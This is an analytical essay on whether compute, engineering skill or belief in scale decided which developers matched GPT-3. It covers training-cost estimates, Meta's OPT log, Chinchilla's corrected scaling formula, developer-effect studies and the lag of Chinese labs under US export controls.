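The same history states explicitly, though, that the group was waiting for GPUs in 2021. The two accounts may refer to different times, since a group can be unable to get machines one year and decide against using them the next. A shortage of compute may also have forced the group to choose between a 20-billion-parameter model soon and a full-size one much later. On balance, a lack of machines still seems to have held EleutherAI back, but the case is less clear than Cottier's summary suggests.

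### Borrowed machines: BLOOM and GLM-130B

Two later projects show what happened when a group without its own cluster did find a sponsor for a full-size model.

BigScience was an open research collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started with two French public computing bodies. Its model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters. French state research agencies gave the project a grant of computer time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face had raised at least $40 million, so BigScience had a well-funded backer, but its main source of compute was the state.

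Unusually, BigScience let almost anyone contribute, and the most capable contributors stood out, which Cottier describes as crowd-sourcing talent. The project could also build on Megatron and DeepSpeed, as AI21 had. The French state already had a supercomputer, but it took Hugging Face and its collaborators to train a language model on it.

A research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed GLM-130B and announced it in August 2022. The model has 130 billion parameters and works in English and Chinese. Zhipu.AI, a Chinese startup, paid for all the training compute. The developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about 1 percentage point on a broad test of knowledge, 4 points on predicting the last word of a passage and 9 points on a mixed set of tasks. Cottier suspects that they picked tests that favored the model but thinks it is probably better than GPT-3.

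This is about as close as the episode comes to an experiment on universities. No university had matched GPT-3 on its own, but a university group apparently did when a company provided the compute. The date makes this result harder to interpret, because by August 2022 Meta had published its logbook, DeepMind had described Gopher at length, and the free software had improved. The same group with the same sponsor might have failed in early 2021.

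Sponsorship brought academic and independent groups in the West to roughly where OpenAI had been in 2020, but about two years later. Cottier expects sponsorship to matter less at the frontier, because groups that need it start with fewer resources and will usually stay behind companies that can pay for their own compute. China may be different, since state-backed institutes there, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory, work closely with leading developers.

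A sponsor can also change its mind or run short. EleutherAI was promised enough GPUs more than a year before it released its model, but it didn't receive them. Naver, which could buy its own machine, went from the announcement to a working model in seven months.

### Did the machines come first, or the belief in scale?

Lee reported that Naver already had models to surpass GPT-3 in mind when it announced its supercomputer. The company bought the machine to carry out an existing idea, which is a problem for any argument that compute decided who could follow OpenAI.

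Naver could easily afford the compute. It had assets of about $13 billion, and even a $10 million training run would have cost less than a thousandth of that. In a survey of Korean clusters before October 2020, Naver would have appeared as a company without enough compute, but in one taken a few months later, it would have seemed to be evidence that companies with large clusters build large models.

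The developers differ in what they had when the GPT-3 paper came out and in what they did next:

| Developer | Large cluster in May 2020? | What it did | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | yes, through Google | expanded work begun in late 2019 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 |
| Google | yes | gave such models a higher priority later | PaLM, April 2022 |
| Meta | unclear, but easily affordable | started a copy in about October 2021 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
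| Naver | no | bought a supercomputer | HyperCLOVA, May 2021 |
| AI21 Labs | no | rented GPUs with investors' money | Jurassic-1 Jumbo, August 2021 |
| EleutherAI | no | relied on sponsors | 20 billion parameters, February 2022 |
| BigScience | no | won a state grant | BLOOM, 2022 |
| Tsinghua group | no | found a company to pay | GLM-130B, August 2022 |

Most of these developers had no suitable cluster at the start and looked for one because they wanted to train a large model. Belief in scale was therefore a confounder, since it helped produce both the compute and the model. Simply comparing developers that had clusters with those that didn't will exaggerate the clusters' effect.

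However, belief alone didn't get a developer compute. EleutherAI was as convinced as anyone, but it got only some free TPU time and a promise of more. Naver and AI21 shared that conviction and had the money to pay for GPUs. A developer that wanted a model like GPT-3 needed wealth or a generous sponsor to get the machines, and how soon it got them depended on the same things.

Having compute may also have helped labs discover how useful it was. OpenAI's confidence in scale rested on experiments in which Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes, which took a good deal of computing. A lab with only a few GPUs could read the results but could hardly check them at a useful scale. This argument has limits, though, because Google had more opportunity than almost anyone to learn that scale mattered and was slow to act on it.

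The importance of compute also depends on whether we measure access by company or by team. Google had plenty of chips, but if its managers wouldn't give a language team a whole pod for two months, that team was in much the same position as a university group. Measuring by team makes compute look more important, because a team can't train a model on chips assigned to someone else. But such a team would not necessarily have been helped if Google had owned more chips, because it needed a manager who believed in the project.

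### Necessary, sufficient or decisive?

The claim that compute decided who could follow OpenAI can mean several things, and the cases support them to very different degrees.

The claim that compute was necessary holds up well. Nobody is known to have matched GPT-3 in 2021 without a large cluster, and the groups that lacked one either fell short of GPT-3, as EleutherAI did, or waited for a sponsor. The amount needed depended on the methods of the time, and Chinchilla lowered it in 2022. But after a threefold reduction, a developer would still have needed hundreds of good GPUs for a month or more.

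Compute was clearly not sufficient. Google had it but was late, Amazon rented it to others, and LaMDA used as much as GPT-3 with worse results. Meta may have fallen short of GPT-3 even with OpenAI's paper to follow.

Whether compute was the main determinant depends on which developers we compare. Black and Cottier estimate that EleutherAI would have had a fair chance of matching GPT-3 within about a year if someone had given it a thousand A100s in January 2021, and almost no chance without them. Another thousand TPUs would probably have changed nothing at Google. It would have moved faster if its managers had been as convinced as OpenAI's were in 2019.

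Compute was probably the main barrier for small companies, volunteers and universities that already wanted to build a model like GPT-3. For the largest technology companies, the main barrier was deciding that it was worth doing. Both kinds of company matched GPT-3 in 2021. AI21 had to risk a noticeable part of its capital on renting GPUs, while DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia had the machines or could readily get them. Unlike Meta and Amazon, those three decided in 2021 to use that computing power for a very large language model.

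## Was know-how a smaller barrier than compute?

EleutherAI's volunteers had too few GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size, but nobody knows whether they had the skill. Compute and know-how are hard to rank because they have no common unit. Within know-how, algorithmic insights spread more easily than engineering skill, because everyone can learn an insight from a single paper, while people mostly acquire engineering skill by working on very large runs.

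OpenAI had already published most of the insight that the developers of 2021 needed. Cottier therefore compares compute mainly with engineering skill, except at DeepMind and Google, where he thinks the barrier was a failure to appreciate what scale would bring.

### What GPT-3 and its copy cost

In the study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates what OpenAI spent on GPT-3 and what Meta spent two years later on OPT-175B. The ranges are 90% intervals.

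| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier calculated the cost of each final run from its training compute, the chips' utilisation and the price of computing time. To include experiments and failed runs, he assumed a whole project uses 3 times as much compute as its final run, with a range of 2 to 5. He based this multiplier on his own judgement and the opinion of one researcher at an AI company, who thought at least half of a project's compute goes on preliminary work. The totals in the table are more than three times the cost of the final runs, presumably because Cottier multiplied whole ranges with long upper tails rather than their central values.

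Meta's training log supports the cost estimate for OPT-175B, but there is no similar check on the GPT-3 estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites a price of $2,500 an hour from the log. Over 793.5 hours of training, that comes to $1.98 million, which is within Cottier's earlier interval.

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, which Cottier attributes mainly to the A100. Labour cost much less than compute in both projects. For an average project of this kind, Cottier estimates that compute makes up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, with an interval of 64 to 98%. He also puts compute at 16 times the cost of labour, which would make its share 94% rather than 87%, but labour is a small part of the total in either case. Data cost even less than labour, and Cottier estimates that collecting GPT-3's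 raw training text would cost about $660,000.

### What salaries leave out

Cottier acknowledges that talent can be the main bottleneck even when salaries are a small part of a project's budget, because it takes time and money to produce enough people with the right skills. His figure for labour costs also leaves out benefits and recruiting.

The estimated cost of engineers depends heavily on whether it covers only the project or their full contracts. Ten engineers at $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for a six-month project. But good engineers may refuse a contract shorter than one or two years, which would raise the cost to between $1.5 and $3 million, about as much as the final training run of OPT-175B.

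The 2024 paper, which Cottier wrote with colleagues at Epoch and Stanford, attributes more of the cost to staff. It covers four models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B. When the researchers count company shares as pay, staff account for 29 to 49% of development costs. Without company shares, staff account for 19 to 33% and compute for 67 to 81%, compared with the earlier 87% for compute.

Their estimate of the hardware cost is also much lower, at $4 million for all of GPT-3's development. They count only the value the chips lose while the project uses them, which makes sense for a company that already owns a cluster and has other work for it. Cottier and colleagues find that renting costs about twice as much on average, and buying the machines outright costs 10 to 100 times as much. Compute therefore costs a newcomer far more than it costs Google, even if both train the same model.

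The staff figures are rough too. The researchers had to guess what share of time the people listed on each paper had spent on the model, and settled on a median of 20%.

Cottier gives more weight to skill in his forecasts than in his cost shares. In late 2022 he estimated how many more developers would build a model like GPT-3 by August 2024, now that compute had become cheaper. He expected about 100 before considering talent, then cut the number to 20 to account for it. The adjustment was intuitive, but it implies that four out of five developers with enough money would fail to assemble a capable team in time.

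The people in short supply were mostly engineers. In the teams that Cottier studied, about 40% of members worked on infrastructure tasks, such as splitting the model across many chips or making training efficient. A researcher who had trained large models told him that universities struggle to hire such people. The work requires different skills from those a doctoral student learns, and it does little for an academic career.

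### How far could money replace skill?

A less skilled team wastes more computing time, so up to a point it can make up for its inexperience with a larger budget. Cottier put this into a simple model:

total budget = final-run compute × list price × share of list price paid × trial factor / utilisation

The list price is the rent for an A100 on Google's cloud, which Cottier put at $0.0026 per 10^15 operations at full speed. At that price, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations would cost $816,000, assuming the chips always ran at full speed, there was no discount, and no attempts failed. The trial factor is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run.

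Cottier worked through three cases:

| | Leading lab | AI startup | Small, fairly inexperienced team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Trial factor | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of list price paid | 30% | 35% | 63% |
| Resulting budget | $1.0 million | $2.9 million | $8.6 million |

Allowing for error, Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven labs could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million ($0.5 million to $5 million). He was fairly confident that this group included Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and thought Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu were less likely to belong. With about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), four people would have been enough if they had a combined two years of full-time experience with models of at least a billion parameters.

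By this formula, $2 million was a tight budget for anyone but a leading lab. The small team pays 63% of the list price, the rate for a one-year rental, and gets 30% utilisation. One perfect final run would cost it 816,000 × 0.63 / 0.3, or $1.7 million, leaving less than $300,000 for all tests, crashes and false starts. A leading lab with the same $2 million could use four times the compute of the final run.

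In this model, the small team's budget is 8.75 times the leading lab's. The leading lab's better utilisation accounts for a factor of 1.7, its fewer trials for 2.5, and its cheaper computing time for 2.1. But the cheaper computing time has little to do with skill. Cottier assumed that a developer with its own hardware effectively gets 70% off the rental price, and he included this discount in his "talent factor" because the best teams tend to work at companies with data centres. Without the discount, skill accounts for a factor of about four.

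EleutherAI did better than the model would predict for a group of volunteers. It reached 37.5% utilisation on its 20-billion-parameter model and used only about a third of its compute on preliminary work, which gives a trial factor of 1.5. If it had been equally efficient with a model of GPT-3's size, renting the compute at the one-year rate would have cost about $2.1 million, which Cottier thought only leading labs could manage. Stella Biderman, one of the main contributors, told him this was an exceptional case. The group had learned a lot from its smaller models and probably been a bit lucky.

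Another weakness of the model is that it lets money replace any amount of skill. In practice, a team that can't find out why its run keeps failing may never finish, whatever its budget. Cottier was 70% confident that the conclusions were roughly right.

### What the engineers did all day

Meta's published log gives the best picture of what this skill involved. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and estimates that software restarted it automatically another 70 times or more. That is nearly two restarts a day. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed any that looked faulty and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They removed more than 100 servers in all, although the run's 992 GPUs would have filled only 124 at eight per server.

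The other recurring problem was divergence. A model's error normally falls during training, but sometimes it shoots up and doesn't come back down. Meta's engineers found that they could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. They also learned to recognise warning signs in the model's internal numbers and to choose a saved copy from before these appeared. Some other ideas failed. For example, they tried a simpler training method, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back.

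The team could not work all this out in advance on small models. The abstract of an @Scale talk about the project lists the limits of transferring results from small experiments as a main topic. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team gave up on its first full-scale attempt after seeing major problems in the live measurements, and had no time to search thoroughly for good settings.

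Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates how much time was lost to interruptions. At the speed Meta reported, the run needed about 33 days of computing, but it took between 56 and 63 days, so the job was running for only 52 to 59% of the time. Some of the gap may be due to slower running rather than stoppages, because the speed Meta reported was the highest it reached. If Meta paid $2,500 an hour for the whole period, the bill was $3.4 to $3.8 million, rather than the $2 million that 33 days would have cost.

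Other developers had similar trouble. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that one or two GPUs failed every week on a cluster of 384. *LLM-jp* (2024), from a Japanese group, says that nobody still fully understood why training diverges and that developers had to deal with it by trial and error. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes hardware failures as usual in such projects and recommends queuing jobs in advance, so that the next one starts when the current one crashes.

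Most of these remedies are simple once someone has written them down. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), an American research centre with its own supercomputers, now teaches them in a course for people who may never have trained a language model at scale. In 2021, teams had to discover many of them during their own runs, which required a large cluster and enough spare computing time to repeat lost work. Small groups' apparent lack of know-how was therefore partly a result of their lack of compute.

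### Nvidia's free code

Nvidia lowered the engineering barrier by releasing the code for Megatron-LM. It published the first version in September 2019, along with a model of about 8 billion parameters. In April 2021, its researchers explained how to combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on thousands of GPUs, and released the code for that too. OpenAI had never published the software it used for GPT-3, so Nvidia had to solve these problems again, but other developers could then use Nvidia's code.

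AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, BigScience and Meta all built on Megatron-LM. By the time Meta trained OPT-175B, the package included an example script for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues at Meta used the script's settings to initialize their model's weights. During the run, they switched to a newer version of the code, which made training faster and more stable.

A graduate student who had copied GPT-2 said that with Megatron's code and enough money, a high school student could do it. Cottier makes a similar claim about GPT-3 and the later version of the code. Judging by Meta's log, this seems to go too far. The code spared the team a lot of programming, but they still had to work out which server was faulty and what to do when the model diverged. Sid Black of EleutherAI was glad to have Megatron-LM and found it very fast, but also frustrating and slow to adapt.

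### Chinchilla: the case for insight

In March 2022, DeepMind published a result that would have helped every developer on the 2021 list and OpenAI. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to use a given amount of compute. They found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model.

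To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would perform better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, clearly beat Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3 and 1.1 for Gopher.

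Researchers give different reasons for the earlier mistake. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to using results from early in training, before the models had finished improving. Others point to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

#### How much compute would it have saved?

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

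The first number is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002

The text penalty is four times the parameter penalty, so OpenAI had made its model too large for the amount of text.

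To find the cheapest model with the same loss, keep the two penalties' sum at 0.312 but divide it differently. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so 1% more parameters costs as much as 1% more tokens. At the cheapest point, either increase must therefore lower the loss by the same amount, which happens when

0.34 × parameter penalty = 0.28 × text penalty

For GPT-3, the left side is 0.021 and the right side 0.070. They become equal when the parameter penalty is 0.141 and the text penalty 0.171. Solving each term for its unknown gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, and

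6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion = 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a third of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23, and it is the threefold saving that Cottier reports.

#### A faulty formula

The formula has since turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. The exponent for tokens should have been 0.2849 rather than 0.28, which matters when the number it applies to is in the hundreds of billions. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early, as the researchers there confirmed. Repeating the calculation for GPT-3 with better numbers shrinks the saving:

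| Version of the formula | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.0 times | 78 |
| Without rounding | 20 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 times | 52 |
| Corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 times | 19 |

The corrected version is more believable because it agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and found by two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms DeepMind's basic advice. For a model of GPT-3's quality, though, the advice was worth a factor of about 1.6 rather than 3. The 1.6 figure is also only a prediction about loss on DeepMind's text, and models with equal loss can get different test scores.

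By this measure, the insight mattered less than good engineering. Google achieved at least twice the utilisation training LaMDA on TPUs that OpenAI had achieved training GPT-3 on V100s, though the hardware accounts for part of that difference.

The correction also changes how much Chinchilla would have helped EleutherAI, which used 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP on its largest model. The published formula implies that the volunteers could have matched GPT-3's loss with only 14% more compute, while the corrected formula implies that they would have needed about twice what they used.

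Chinchilla's finding would also have made the engineering easier. At 12 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 41-billion-parameter model takes 492 gigabytes, which fits in a single server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s. GPT-3 needs at least four such servers. A small team could have avoided pipeline parallelism, though it would have had to collect more than twice as much text as OpenAI used.

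None of the developers of 2021 had this knowledge, so it can't explain why some of them matched GPT-3 and others didn't. Finding it also took a great deal of compute. DeepMind trained 400 models for the study, which few organisations could have done. Once DeepMind had published the result, others could use it immediately. BigScience was already training BLOOM and responded by adding 25 billion tokens to the run. Under DeepMind's rule, a model with BLOOM's 176 billion parameters needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, more than eight times the maximum BigScience had planned, and it was too late to choose a smaller model.

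## Do larger samples of later models give the same answer?

About ten developers tried to match GPT-3, too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of skill, money and belief in scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared a much larger sample of later models, 809 from October 2022 to March 2025, to estimate how much of a test score comes from compute and how much from a developer's own methods.

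### How the study divides up a test score

The three MIT researchers took scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in many academic subjects, and calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They then fitted this equation:

ln(right / wrong) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Percentages are awkward here because a model at 95% can gain at most 5 points, while log-odds have no upper limit. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score 69%.

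The period effect is the same for every model from one of three periods, so it captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the same for all of a company's models, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. Dividing an effect by 0.789, the unrounded coefficient, and raising 10 to that power turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. For shared progress between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which begins in July 2024, this gives

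10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 7.5

A developer in the last period therefore needed 7.5 times less compute for the same score. Oddly, the effect for the middle period is 0.702, so shared methods apparently did not improve between the second period and the third. The estimates are imprecise, though, so there may have been some progress.

| Source of difference | Size, as a factor of compute | Share of variation in scores |
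|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles | 32% |
| Shared progress | 7.5 between the first and last periods | about 7% |
| Developer | up to 61 | 14% |
| Individual model | 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 47% |

Mertens and colleagues summarise the developer's share as 14 to 18%, but it reaches 34% in one of their smaller samples, which cover only ten major developers. Most surprisingly, the last row shows that two models from the same company can differ about 40-fold in how well they turn compute into test scores, so even skilled teams can't reliably repeat their best work.

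The result is different for the best models. The top scorer in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30%, and in the last it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 5,000-fold, which by the equation adds 3.7 × 0.79 = 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. A loss of 1.3 partly offset these gains, because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's norm than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

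Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score a modest 15% fell 50-fold in under two and a half years. About half of that drop came from shared progress and half from companies' own techniques.

### What a developer effect contains

The 61-fold advantage is Nvidia's lead over a group of small developers, and Microsoft's lead is almost as large. Among the ten major companies, the widest gap is about 27-fold, between Nvidia and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

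These factors reflect not only ideas but also better training data, fine-tuning, engineering skill and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Nvidia used distillation to make Minitron 4B, the smallest major-developer model to reach 15%. It cut down a much larger model and trained what was left to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues put Minitron's compute at 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. That figure evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of what looks like a secret technique is compute that Nvidia had already used.

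*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study of progress in language models, leaves distilled models out for this reason.

We also learn little from the study about the companies whose secrets would be most interesting. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the standard error is so large that the true factor could be anything from a fifth to several hundred. Anthropic's estimated advantage is almost as uncertain. And the 809 models represent far fewer training runs, since 770 entries in the main source, a public leaderboard, are versions of only 211 base models.

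### Problems with the compute figures

Closed labs rarely publish parameter or token counts. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model from Elon Musk's company xAI that had the largest training run in Epoch's list of recent models.

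The starting point is also low. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first period of this dataset, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Measured from GPT-4, frontier compute grew about 190-fold rather than 5,000-fold.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and still found that compute mattered most. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73%. They give its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch's figure of 3.4 × 10^24. They seem to have used the rule for dense models, which multiplies 6 by the total number of parameters and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 10^25.8. But it is a sparse model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each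 token, and using that number instead gives almost exactly Epoch's figure.

By Epoch's figure, compute grew only about fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, which would add 0.5 to the log-odds. The scores imply a rise of 1.8, so compute would explain little more than a quarter of it. This calculation can't replace the study's estimate, because correcting the compute figures for every sparse model would also change the 0.79. But the range of 80 to 90% is sensitive to the compute figures used, and DeepSeek was probably much more efficient than its place at the bottom of the ten suggests.

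Even a perfect version of the study would tell us about 2021 only by analogy. Its sample begins more than two years after the GPT-3 paper and several months after Chinchilla, so most of these developers knew things that nobody knew in 2021. The sample also includes only models that developers finished and released, so it misses organisations that wanted to train a large model but couldn't get the chips, as happened to EleutherAI in 2021.

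### When a better method only works at scale

Such studies usually treat compute and methods as separate contributions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the effect of compute from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. With two generations of Meta's Llama models as the reference, it estimates that efficiency at the frontier improved four- or fivefold a year, with 95% intervals of 1 to 10 and 2 to 10. Mertens and colleagues' factor of 7.5 is equivalent to about 3.5 a year, but it covers only shared progress.

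Such a rate is most useful if it is the same for large and small developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes it is because it lacks the data to test this. Two other papers give reasons to doubt that assumption.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years, while compute grew ten-million-fold. The paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other was the move from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Chinchilla's. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, these two changes would account for a factor of about 3,300, and everything else for a factor of three.

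Both changes are worth more to a developer with more compute. A developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice got further from the best balance of parameters and text as its budget grew, so a small lab had much less to gain from the correction. The exact figure of 88% is uncertain because it depends on extrapolating to larger runs than the researchers could try.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the idea more directly by adding known improvements to a small model. The improvements they had classed as compute-dependent had no effect or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every size they tried. The most important advances tended to be among those classed as compute-dependent.

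This complicates the question of whether compute or know-how matters more. If an idea helps only in large runs, a lab without a cluster gains almost nothing from reading about it. The lab would also struggle to find such ideas itself, because they look useless in the small experiments it can run. Mertens and colleagues tested for a related pattern, whether the benefit of extra compute rose over time. Their estimate goes from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase is well within the margin of error.

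### Chinese labs under export controls

US export controls provide another kind of evidence, because they have restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022 for reasons unrelated to any lab's skill. If compute determines which labs reach the frontier, Chinese labs should trail American ones even when their engineers are just as good.

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and the best Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that China would probably catch up within months while the United States kept its lead in total compute. On Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests, China still trailed in December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145.

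Estimates for 2026 depend on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied only two. The model did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, so eight months is probably the better estimate.

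CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a lag of six months for GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company released in June. The model was four months behind in cybersecurity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that recent open-weight models, including two Chinese ones, trailed by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on one independent index, behind two American models.

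Views had changed by November. In *America and China*, an essay for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

#### Is compute what holds them back?

Outside analysts mostly think so. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says Chinese labs, especially startups, lack compute because of both export controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without the controls, then, most Chinese labs would have less compute than their American rivals.

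DeepSeek has also had to ration its service. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes Chinese reports from November that the company had begun to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for non-paying users to save computing power. This is evidence of a shortage of computing power for running models, but the same chips can often train them too.

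A rough calculation shows how long a lag the shortage should cause. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute. Suppose that labs in both countries are equally skilled and that their compute and efficiency grow at the same rates. A Chinese lab then reaches today's frontier once growth in compute and better methods have together made up a factor of seven:

lag in years = ln(7) / ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

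Epoch estimates that the largest runs grew from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 28 months, or about 3.9-fold a year. With a 4.5-fold efficiency gain each year, the lag is ln(7) / ln(17.6) = 0.68 years, or eight months.

That is within the range that Wang and others report, so a shortage of compute could explain the whole lag without any gap in know-how. The close match is partly luck. An efficiency gain anywhere from 1 to 10 a year, the wider of the two intervals, gives a lag of between 6 and 17 months. And the factor of seven compares two countries, whereas the gap between individual training runs is often much larger:

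| Model | Country | Date | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | China | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

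Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the Chinese runs were clearly far smaller. DeepSeek nearly matched Grok 3 with about 1% of its compute. Moonshot used a sixteenth as much compute for Kimi K2 Thinking as OpenAI did for GPT-5. By the same formula, Kimi should have been a year behind, but it was seven months behind OpenAI's o3, which had a higher score in April 2025. This evidence suggests that Chinese labs got more out of their training compute than American labs did.

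#### Efficiency, or borrowed compute?

The labs achieved some of this efficiency themselves. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Kyle Chan describes how DeepSeek redesigned attention to use less computing and memory. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, adopted the design, and Moonshot developed another that can handle up to a million tokens at a time. A lab with plenty of chips has less reason to look for such efficiencies.

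But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the Chinese labs also had help from Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own. The first two gave the labs more compute than the export controls were supposed to allow. The third is a form of distillation, and as with Minitron, the count leaves out the compute that someone else used to train the teacher.

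The size of each contribution is disputed. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents, and 32 servers would hold only 256 chips at the usual eight per server. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts told Fortune this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

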